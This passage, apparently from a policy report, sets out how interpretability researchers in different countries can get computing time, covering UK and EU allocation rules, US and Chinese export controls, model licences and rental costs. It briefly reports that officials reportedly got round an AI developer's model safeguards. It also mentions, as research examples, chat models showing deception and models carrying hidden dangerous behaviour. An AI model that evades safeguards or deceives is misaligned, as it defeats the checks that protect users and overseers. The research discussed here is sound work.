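The Gateway route is the easiest way for researchers in the UK to get time on the Isambard-AI and Zenith supercomputers. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a page last updated on 15 October 2026 by the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The project lead must have a contract with their organisation that runs past the end of the project. UKRI sets no nationality condition. It expects applicants to check international partners under its "trusted research" principles, but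 it does not specify whether a partner abroad may have an account.

A member of the delivery team reads each application and considers whether the use of AI is new, what the project will produce, and how it supports the government's industrial strategy, its "missions" or other policy priorities. Applications then go into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, with priority for newcomers, and UKRI draws lots when there is not enough time for everyone.

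Interpretability research can meet these criteria with some effort. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that "can provide clear explanations for their decisions" and methods that detect bias. The priorities are harder to match because they include economic growth, clean energy and the health service. An applicant could point to digital technology, one of the strategy's eight sectors, but a study of how a model stores facts has no obvious connection to any of the missions.

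Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes another option, a Rapid Access route of up to 20,000 GPU-hours for small and medium-sized organisations registered in the UK, which could suit an independent research laboratory. However, under the Gateway's subsidy rules, from which universities are exempt, the computing may make up at most 70% of a project's eligible costs if a small non-academic organisation is doing industrial research. The organisation has to pay for the rest.

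Larger awards came through the government's *AI open access call*, which closed on 17 July 2026. It offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project from a total of 8 million, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. Its priorities were AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology.

A team studying how a protein model predicts structures would have fitted this call well. A team looking for signs of deception in a chat model would have had to apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms and software tools, and compete with projects that promised new drugs or materials. Other applicants would have judged its proposal, since everyone who applied had to review up to five rival proposals. Academic leads also had to hold a lectureship or an equivalent post, so most doctoral students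 and many postdoctoral researchers could not apply in their own name.

### The European Union

EuroHPC splits each machine's time according to who paid for it. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, the Union's share is proportional to its contribution and can reach 50% on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The host country, or group of host countries, receives the rest. A researcher in Finland, which hosts the LUMI supercomputer, can apply for time from both the national share and the Union's, while a researcher in Tunisia can apply only for the Union's.

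Who may apply for the Union's share depends on the machine's age. For older machines, EuroHPC JU publishes a list of 44 eligible countries and territories. Besides the 27 EU members, it includes the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine, Georgia, Armenia and most of the western Balkans. Tunisia is the only African country on the list, and there are none from Latin America, South Asia or East Asia.

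EuroHPC JU describes these machines as "acquired before 2020", which seems to leave out any bought during 2020. The regulation avoids this gap by referring to machines that the first version of the joint undertaking acquired under a 2018 law. Their users must be in a member state or in a country associated to Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. Countries become associated to an EU programme by agreement, normally in return for a payment.

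For machines acquired after 2020, the country must instead be associated to Horizon 2020's successor, Horizon Europe, or to the Digital Europe Programme. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* repeats this rule but doesn't list the countries, so applicants outside the EU have to find out which programmes their country has joined. The newer machines include JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful in Europe. British researchers qualify because the UK has been associated to Horizon Europe since 2024 and joined EuroHPC in May 2024.

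The newer rule may cover more countries than the old list. Canada, New Zealand and South Korea have each joined one part of Horizon Europe, and the regulation's articles on access do not distinguish between full and partial association. Researchers in those countries would need EuroHPC to confirm that partial association is enough. EuroHPC's governing board can also make exceptions and give computing time to applicants from any country "in duly justified cases", taking the Union's interests into account.

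An academic interpretability group would normally use EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). The call is permanently open, with six cut-off dates in 2026, the last on 11 December. Successful groups get access within a month of the cut-off and keep it for six months. The call doesn't name interpretability, but interpretability fits its scope reasonably well, since it supports research that relies on AI models, with focus areas including ethical AI and large language models.

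EuroHPC's AI for Science allocation is a small part of each machine's time. The ADR Association (2025) puts it at up to 25% of EuroHPC's own share. If EuroHPC applied that limit evenly across its machines, the allocation would be at most an eighth of the time on a machine where the EU holds half. EuroHPC JU warns applicants that high demand may make some parts of its machines unavailable.

Companies apply through the AI Factories, support centres that EuroHPC has set up around its supercomputers. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, small companies can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours with approval in four working days, and more through a slower route. This is much quicker than the academic call, but the access is for industrial innovation.

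One European competition restricts who can lead a bid by ownership as well as location. The Digital SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* describes a contest for organisations with a record of developing large models. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. Companies leading a bid had to be established in the EU and under EU control, so the European subsidiary of an American firm could not lead one. Applications closed in April 2026.

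### The planned gigafactories

The EU's largest planned addition is up to seven "AI gigafactories", none of which exists yet. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each to have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factories have now. On 5 November 2026 EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for one group of bids to 4 February 2027 and left the other at 3 December 2026. The original plan was to select the winners in early 2027 and have the gigafactories operating within 18 months, so researchers are unlikely to use one before the second half of 2028.

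An amendment that the European Union adopted in January 2026 opens the Union's share to users in member states and in countries associated to Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure fund. The public announcement, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), mentions only users "resident in EuroHPC Participating States", which would leave out associated countries that have not joined EuroHPC. The amendment is the binding text, so the wider group should qualify.

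The Union's share of computing time will be much smaller on gigafactories than on existing machines. The Union pays at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and receives a proportional share of the time. The participating states must at least match its payment, and EuroHPC JU lets them allocate their own time. Most of the remaining capacity will belong to the private consortium, which may well sell it. Gigafactories could therefore greatly increase the number of processors in Europe but add less free research time than their size suggests.

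### What 10,000 GPU-hours can do

The British Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours is the smallest fixed-size award in the table, so it is a useful test of whether these programmes give enough computing time. It would last 625 hours, or about 26 days of continuous use, on sixteen 80 GB GPUs, which are enough for Llama 3.1 405B.

Few interpretability groups need a model 24 hours a day. A group that reserved sixteen GPUs for eight hours every working day would use 128 GPU-hours a day and 8,320 over thirteen weeks, which would leave some hours unused. The next table shows roughly how many GPU-hours this and other kinds of work need.

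| Work | Processors | GPU-hours | Within a 10,000-hour award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search for the right place to patch Llama 3.1 405B (1,260 runs) | 16 | 28 | Yes, about 350 times |
| Recording one layer of Llama 3.1 405B for a billion tokens | 16 | 560 | Yes, with 33 TB of storage |
| Training cross-layer transcoders on a model of 9 billion weights | 8 | 2,000 or more | Up to five attempts |
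| Llama 3.1 405B for eight hours every working day for three months | 16 | 8,320 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 on the same timetable | 24 | 12,480 | For about ten weeks |
| Llama 3.1 405B, always available for a year | 16 | 140,160 | No |

The first figure assumes that each run takes five seconds. The second uses a standard estimate of two arithmetic operations per weight per token. For 405 billion weights and a billion tokens, that comes to 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's advertised maximum, would take roughly 560 hours. Real experiments may be slower, especially while a group is still getting its code to work across several machines.

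One small award is therefore enough for a serious patching study of a model with 405 billion weights, and for a sparse autoencoder on one or two of its layers, but not for autoencoders on all 126. The Kimi K3 study would fit if UKRI granted the one-off extra 50% it offers to projects that have used over 90% of their time.

Keeping a model permanently loaded, as NDIF does, would take fourteen Gateway awards. The British open access call could have supplied that many hours, but its scientific priorities did not include running a service for other researchers. Jobs also wait in queues, so researchers may not get sixteen processors at nine o'clock every morning. Still, researchers who meet the conditions can usually get enough GPU-hours to work on large models, so for an experienced group the location rule matters more than the size of the award.

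### Why residents come first

National taxpayers pay for these machines, and their governments have promised them a return in research, skills and economic growth. An outsider who gets free time is using something those taxpayers paid for. The EU ties access to funding most directly, by dividing access time in proportion to money paid.

The argument is stronger when there is not enough computing time for everyone. UKRI describes a "significant shortage" of public computing in the UK and uses lotteries to allocate what there is, and EuroHPC warns of full machines. These are signs of scarcity, but they do not show how many good applications fail. They do make it likely that a resident group would have used an hour given to a foreign group.

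A Gateway award for interpretability research, however, uses only around one part in 4,800 of the roughly 47.7 million GPU-hours that Isambard-AI's processors provide in a year of continuous running. The findings also benefit the country that funds the work. If a researcher in Nairobi discovers that a widely used open-weight model has a hidden dangerous behaviour, the model's users in Bristol are safer too. A finance ministry could answer that the same is true of cancer research, that thousands of small awards add up, and that it will receive the published results whoever pays. But if every country relied on that last argument, researchers in countries without large machines would have nowhere to apply. The UK has made one exception by opening its grants for alignment research to applicants abroad.

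The taxpayer argument is a better reason to require a local project lead than to require every user to work through a US organisation, as NAIRR does. Once an American group has been awarded computing time, letting a foreign co-author log in takes no time away from other applicants, and ACCESS allows this. NAIRR may have other reasons for its stricter rule, such as simpler administration or the wishes of the companies that donate resources, but Michael and Middelkoop do not give one.

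Security concerns lead to different rules from concerns about who paid for a machine. If who paid is the only concern, a programme should welcome a foreign group when the machine has idle time or the group covers the cost. Neither condition reduces the risk that someone might misuse the machine. Location is also a poor security check. NAIRR's general rule admits a citizen of any country who works at an American university but excludes every professor in Kenya.

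Programmes with security restrictions usually set them out as a separate condition, as ACCESS does with its five lists. The EU's gigafactory law leaves the Union's own computing time open to residents of associated countries, but a public body must approve any access agreement with a foreign organisation that might raise security concerns. The ownership test in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge is harder to classify, because it could protect European industry as well as European security.

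For most researchers outside these countries, the location rule is the only barrier. A student in Jakarta whose university is on none of the American lists could have an account on an ACCESS project if someone in the United States led the research and the centre running the machine did not object.

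## What do export controls stop an interpretability researcher from doing?

Researchers who get no time on a public machine can try to buy processors or rent them from a company, and export controls may then apply. These laws require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. US controls matter most for AI because American companies design most of the processors that run large models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls.

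As of early December 2026, US law limits sales of advanced processors to universities in China, Brazil and dozens of other countries. It limits renting them only at large scale, and only for customers based in certain countries. It has no general rule on model weights and does not restrict published research. China has drafted its own controls, which could affect the open-weight models that foreign researchers study.

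### Which chips a university can buy

BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H100's TPP is about 15,800.

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for selling China any chip that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia sold China the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB per second. A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added one based on performance per square millimetre, which covers some slower chips. The new rules took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the licence requirement for all of China, according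 to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). They also extended it to dozens of other countries.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,370 but 96 GB of memory, more than an H100. That suited interpretability well, because holding a large model requires memory more than speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too, and in July the government said it would grant some licences.

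BIS loosened its policy for China further on 15 January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the bureau had presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips, and now decides case by case for some of them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* applies the new policy to Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, with an upper limit of 21,000 TPP. The law firm Pillsbury lists the conditions: a laboratory in the United States must test samples, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, and the recipient must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

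A Chinese university with such a licence could study the largest open models, since two servers with eight H200s each can hold Kimi K3. A group elsewhere could use a single server of Nvidia's newer B300s, which exceed the January policy's speed limit. Because of that limit, a licensed university needs one extra server for this kind of work, but getting the licence is the greater obstacle.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely transit points for smuggled chips. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore install H100s in São Paulo without a licence, but a sale to the University of São Paulo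 requires one.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule restores licence requirements for three older groups of countries, BIS's D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. India and Kenya were in none of the three groups in 2025 and are not on the November rule's list of five.

| University based in | Buying an H100 or H200 (December 2026) | Buying a B300 |
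|---|---|---|
| China | Licence needed, decided case by case | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| India | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Kenya | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Brazil | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 |

The table assumes that the university is not on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Several leading Chinese technical universities are on it, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. They need a licence even for ordinary American equipment.

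The January policy names only China and Macau. A university in Zimbabwe, which was also in the arms-embargoed group in 2025, may therefore face a stricter review than one in Shanghai.

Slower hardware is still available without a licence. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a gaming card made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 4,700 and 24 GB of memory. One card can hold Llama 3.1 8B, so a student in Beijing can run the Louvre experiment on a desktop computer. Llama 3.1 405B would take 34 cards at 2 bytes per weight, and they would exchange data slowly because gaming cards lack the fast connections of server processors.

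Chinese chips also carry a legal risk. BIS suspects that the makers of certain advanced Chinese processors, including some of Huawei's Ascend series, used American technology without permission, and in May 2025 it warned that using these chips could breach US export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that the penalties can include imprisonment. A university in Nairobi that accepted donated Ascend servers would have to consider this risk, although it could buy H100s freely.

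### Renting chips in another country

Until last month, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could legally rent them in Malaysia and use them remotely. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

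The November rule narrows this freedom without classifying rental as an export. BIS still controls the movement of the chips, but it now requires a licence if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that serves organisations whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A licence is also required if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms.

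The rule applies only above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A research group using 24 H100s to study Kimi K3 would use about 380,000 TPP, or 3% of the limit. Academic use of rented chips therefore seems safe, but the word "aggregate" in the threshold makes this uncertain. If a data centre has to add up the use of all its customers from embargoed countries, a small university could be one of many that together exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster identifies the method of aggregation, which can also combine several linked data centres, as a key issue for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

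Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. The rule's summary includes no equivalent exemption for academic research. Data centres that already served large customers of this kind have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them.

Four features of the rule limit its effect on researchers:

- It depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, so it does not cover a Chinese citizen who works at a university in Germany and rents through that university.
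- It covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Renting from a data centre inside the United States therefore appears to remain outside it.
- The duty to get a licence falls on suppliers and data-centre operators, who have to investigate who owns their customers.
- Researchers in Brazil and Indonesia may still rent, although their universities now need a licence to buy. The student in Jakarta can legally rent sixteen H100s for an afternoon from any company willing to provide them.

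US sanctions separately prohibit most American services to Iran, Cuba and North Korea, whatever the amount of computing.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to chips. The department could then set rules for how customers use a chip, whether the data centre is in Virginia or Malaysia. To become law, the bill would also need approval from the Senate and the president.

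### Model weights

For four months in 2025, the United States was also preparing to control the export of model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the export control list. Exporting them to most of the world would have required a licence. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

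The rule exempted published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling them would have served little purpose. An interpretability researcher abroad could still have downloaded Llama or DeepSeek. The rule would have affected projects in which an American developer wanted to put a closed model on a foreign partner's servers, for example so that a university in India could study its activations.

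The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Eighteen allied countries and territories had easy access, and arms-embargoed countries had almost none. Most others, including India, Kenya and Brazil, were in between. Buyers there could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, after a simple notification. That is far more than any interpretability group needs. A Brazilian university would have been better off under this rule than it is now, while Indian and Kenyan universities are slightly better off without it.

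BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The November 2026 rule formally removed it. Morrison Foerster confirm that this also removed 4E091, the category for weights, and the new rule on chips and data centres does not replace that category.

The government can still act against a single model. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report based on a copy of the letter obtained by Bloomberg, the company needed a licence before giving access to any foreigner anywhere in the world, including inside the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, but he cited a law on civilian technology that rival countries' armed forces could use for intelligence.

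*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's response to these concerns, which the official called "recklessness".

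Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, Americans included, but by October it was offering a later version, Fable 5.1. Few interpretability researchers outside the company would have lost an experiment, because they had no access to the weights. The letter matters more as a precedent, because it treated the use of a hosted model as an export. BIS had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it receives no export. A similar letter could stop foreign researchers from using structured access, in which approved outsiders run experiments on a model they do not hold. It could also affect foreign employees on a developer's own interpretability team.

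### Technical knowledge

Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a "deemed export". Showing someone a file, explaining a method aloud or letting them inspect equipment can count as a release. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status are not foreign persons under this rule.

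Sharing information with a foreign national requires a licence only if sending it to that person's country would. The control list includes detailed designs for advanced chips but not interpretability methods, so an interpretability researcher could send most of what they know to most countries even without an exclusion. Two exclusions in the Export Administration Regulations also remove nearly all academic work from the rules.

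**Published information** is technology or software that its owner has made public without restricting further sharing. It includes material in journals, at open conferences, in libraries and on public websites, as well as manuscripts sent to co-authors or editors with the intention of publishing them.

**Fundamental research** is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted publication restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a paper beforehand for its own confidential data or for patent issues, but may not control whether the results are published.

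The exclusions cover information and software but not equipment, and they do not automatically cover confidential material that a company supplies for the research.

The export regulations do not cover a published interpretability paper. Its author may discuss it with a student from Iran, present it in Shanghai, or explain a figure to someone at a university on the Entity List.

Export controls also don't cover public code libraries. Anyone may download NNsight, so NDIF needs no licence for a user in Harbin. If a team keeps new code in a closed repository and has no plan to release it, the code is subject to the regulations. The team could normally still share it with researchers in Kenya or India without a licence, because the code would fall under EAR99, the residual category for unlisted items. The team would need a licence to share it with a university on the Entity List.

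Whether export controls apply to an unpublished joint project depends on its terms. If researchers in Boston and Nairobi are looking for signs of deception in DeepSeek R1 and intend to publish everything, their drafts, code and conversations count as fundamental research. The exclusion for such research no longer protects the project if an American company joins, supplies the weights of a closed model and reserves the right to block publication. The researchers then have to check how the regulations classify the material. Now that the category for weights has been removed, they probably won't need a licence to share the material with Kenya, unless the government has sent the company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

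If the Boston group instead wants to give its partners a server, it needs a licence to send H100s to São Paulo but not to Nairobi, whatever the purpose of the research.

The Entity List also affects models from China. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Zhipu, which develops the open GLM models, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The list restricts what others may supply to Zhipu. An American may still download and study its published weights, but sending the company unreleased code to fix a fault could require a licence.

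### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of 14 of these and require a licence for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned technologies include the core technology of large models trained on especially sensitive state data. Public consultation ended on 15 November.

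荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, sets out when the core technology of a large model would need a licence. Any one of these conditions is enough:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is below the limit but reached the top ten. The ranking condition will stay relevant as models grow, since there will always be a top ten. Any Chinese model good enough to substitute for the best closed models is likely to meet that condition.

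AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. 荣 concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro will face no real restriction. The controls therefore do not affect the weights researchers have already downloaded or the copies on Hugging Face. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption does not cover it.

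It is less clear how the controls apply to a new model, because its weights are not public until the developer releases them. In the proposal, the commerce ministry promises simplified licences for open-source exports, and developers must register certain transfers in advance until the final rules take effect. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas.

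Releases have continued so far. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the proposed size limit, in November, after the duty to register had begun. However, one release during a consultation is weak evidence about the final system. A registration that takes days would hardly affect researchers, but a licence that officials can delay or refuse would let the government decide which models foreigners can examine. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI (Zhipu's newer name) about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

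If China stopped the release of its best models, foreign researchers would keep the existing ones, but after a year without comparable releases from anywhere, the four-month lag that Mozilla estimates would grow to sixteen months. Mistral Large 4, a smaller but serious alternative, would still be available. Most published interpretability work uses models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far below the draft's limit on size, so the loss would affect the minority of researchers who study the largest systems.

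The draft's rules on access are particularly unhelpful for interpretability. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, but these normally give only black-box access. One way for a foreign institute to get white-box access is to have the model placed on servers abroad, and the draft requires a licence for this if the model is restricted and unpublished. A British laboratory could therefore send ERNIE 5.0 as many questions as it liked, but Baidu would need permission to let the laboratory host the model and read its activations.

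### Where caution goes beyond the law

Public cases include both legal prohibitions and restrictions that organisations imposed on themselves. None of the well-known cases concerns interpretability, but they involve the same or similar rules.

Export controls can forbid sharing research data with foreign students. In 2008, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of breaking the law on arms exports by giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from a US Air Force drone project. That law is stricter than the rules for civilian technology, and the project's contract restricted who could see the data. Studying an open-weight model for publication involves neither arms export law nor such a contract.

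The Entity List can also cut off research software. In June 2020 MathWorks, the American company that makes the engineering program MATLAB, ended the Harbin Institute of Technology's access after the US government added the university to the list. The company was following the law, since MATLAB is a commercial product. Free libraries such as NNsight do not depend on a supplier's permission in this way.

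The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large scientific publisher, briefly restricted researchers more than US export controls required. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, IEEE told its editors not to use the company's employees as peer reviewers. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

The US Defense Department told 30 universities to audit their work with foreign institutions on its research-risk list, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin published in Shenzhen in August. ACCESS also checks collaborators against this list. A university lawyer may find it simpler to discourage a joint paper than to document why it is allowed, even though an audit does not make the paper illegal.

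The November rule gives data-centre operators a similar reason to be careful, because they must find out who ultimately owns each customer and face penalties if they should have known that a customer was over the limit. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing for customers from embargoed countries. A Chinese university that wants 24 processors for a week is probably within the law, but the operator may still turn it away because checking its ownership and partners could cost more than the rental earns.

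## What do licences, cloud contracts and providers' terms add?

A researcher with no public award and no server downloads a model under its developer's licence, rents processors from a cloud company, and often pays for a commercial AI service to help with the work. Some of these contracts treat countries differently, in ways that do not closely follow export law. For example, the strictest licence terms affect Europeans, who can mostly buy chips freely.

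### Licences that exclude Europeans

A licence is the developer's permission to use the weights. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone in any country use, change and share the files if they keep the copyright notices. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Other developers write their own licences, sometimes with territorial limits.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* gives users a "worldwide" licence, which they accept by clicking a button or using the files. But for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence rights from individuals "domiciled in" the European Union and from companies with their "principal place of business" there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal.

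Domicile usually means a person's permanent home, so an Indian student spending a year in Paris may be allowed to study Maverick while their French supervisor is not. The clause does not mention universities, and a public university is not obviously a company, so it is unclear whether the clause covered the eDIF team from Ansbach's tests of Maverick on a German cluster.

People in the EU may still use products built on these models, because the policy exempts "end users". Someone in the EU who patched Maverick's activations through a remote service hosted elsewhere might count as an end user, but Meta seems to have written the exemption for ordinary customers.

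Meta had announced this approach in July 2024, before an earlier multimodal release. RightsTech's *Meta won't release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, excludes more countries. Tencent's (2025) licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* lists the text model Hunyuan-7B, from July 2025, under a "Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement", but Tencent writes a version of this agreement for each release, so a researcher in Seoul should read the territory clause in the version that comes with the model they want.

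| Model | Licence | Territorial limit |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | MIT | None |
| Llama 3.1, all sizes (2024) | Meta's own | None for these text-only models |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (2025) | Meta's own | No rights for individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) | Tencent's own | Does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea |

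A developer can change its terms with each release, so a permissive licence on last year's model is no guarantee for this year's.

These exclusions do little harm to most interpretability research on language models. A group in Munich that cannot use Maverick can study Llama 3.1 405B, which is about the same size, or DeepSeek R1. The clause does more harm when the research is about Maverick itself, for example when a team in California reports a hidden behaviour in the model and a European team wants to repeat the experiment.

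Europeans can still obtain the files, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. But researchers have to name the model they studied when they publish, and a university's legal office may not want to be the test case. So a student in Munich may lack the right to use Maverick on the public supercomputer they can apply for. A student in Jakarta is allowed to study the model but has no public supercomputer to run it on.

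### Downloads that need approval

Some developers also require people to request access before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, users can read a "gated" model's description, but the files stay locked until they share their contact details. The developer can approve requests automatically or review each one. On its Llama forms, Meta has asked for the applicant's name, date of birth, country and employer, and has recorded a location based on their IP address.

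A developer can refuse people by country without writing a country restriction into its terms. It doesn't have to give a reason, so outsiders cannot tell how often refusals are based on country. A rejected applicant may not know whether the problem was their nationality, a missing employer or a mistyped date.

Gating is a weak barrier for popular models. Meta's licence allows people to share the files if they include the agreement, and many ungated copies are available. The licence terms still apply to anyone who uses a copy, so a European gains no right to study Llama 4 by finding an ungated one. A refusal matters more on NDIF, where a rejected applicant cannot run experiments on the model even if they could easily find a copy elsewhere.

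Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China without special software since 2023, so researchers there use mirror sites or ModelScope, a similar library run by Alibaba. Downloading is less convenient this way, but they can still get the main open models.

### What sixteen rented processors cost

Cloud companies charge by the hour, and prices depend on the supplier, the length of the contract and demand. In 2025, specialist companies commonly charged about $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, and the largest clouds often charged more. Because prices change quickly, the table shows the cost of several jobs on Llama 3.1 405B at three hourly rates.

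| Job | GPU-hours | At $2 | At $4 | At $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search for the right place to patch (1,260 runs) | 28 | $56 | $112 | $224 |
| Recording one layer for a billion tokens | 560 | $1,120 | $2,240 | $4,480 |
| Sixteen processors for 625 hours | 10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Sixteen processors for a year | 140,160 | $280,320 | $560,640 | $1,121,280 |

The third row matches the small British award, which researchers in the UK can get free. Users also pay for the time it takes to copy the 810 GB of weights to the rented machines. At 1 GB per second this takes about fourteen minutes, and all sixteen processors are billed throughout, which adds nearly four GPU-hours to each session that starts without the weights already in place. Moving data out costs more, because large clouds often charge around 9 cents per gigabyte. Downloading the 33 TB from the recording job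 would cost close to $3,000, more than the recording itself at $4 an hour.

A single search on a very large model therefore costs about as much as a textbook, but most individuals cannot afford months of exploratory work. A student learning the method will also pay the full hourly rate for many hours of code that fails.

At $4 an hour, 10,000 GPU-hours cost $40,000, which is a much heavier burden in some countries than in others. In Britain, the minimum stipend for publicly funded doctoral students was £20,780 in 2025–26, or about $28,000, so the computing would cost nearly a year and a half of income. India's junior research fellowship pays ₹37,000 a month, roughly $5,000 a year, so the same computing would cost about eight years' income.

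Students do not normally pay for equipment from their stipends, but research allowances can be small. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research gives its fellows ₹20,000 a year for expenses, or about $220. At $4 an hour, that pays for two searches on Llama 3.1 405B. Indian researchers who qualify for the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised processors can pay much less. At the average rate the government advertised in 2025, about ₹65 an hour, 10,000 GPU-hours would cost about $7,000.

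Private funding can close the computing gap for a few people. According to the grant-finding site Granted, Anthropic's safety fellowship includes about $60,000 of computing for four months' work, while most academic grants for AI safety include very little. At $4 an hour, $60,000 buys 15,000 GPU-hours, 50% more than the British award. Fellows can receive their stipends in US, British or Canadian currency, which suggests that the programme is mainly intended for people who live in those countries.

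### Opening a cloud account

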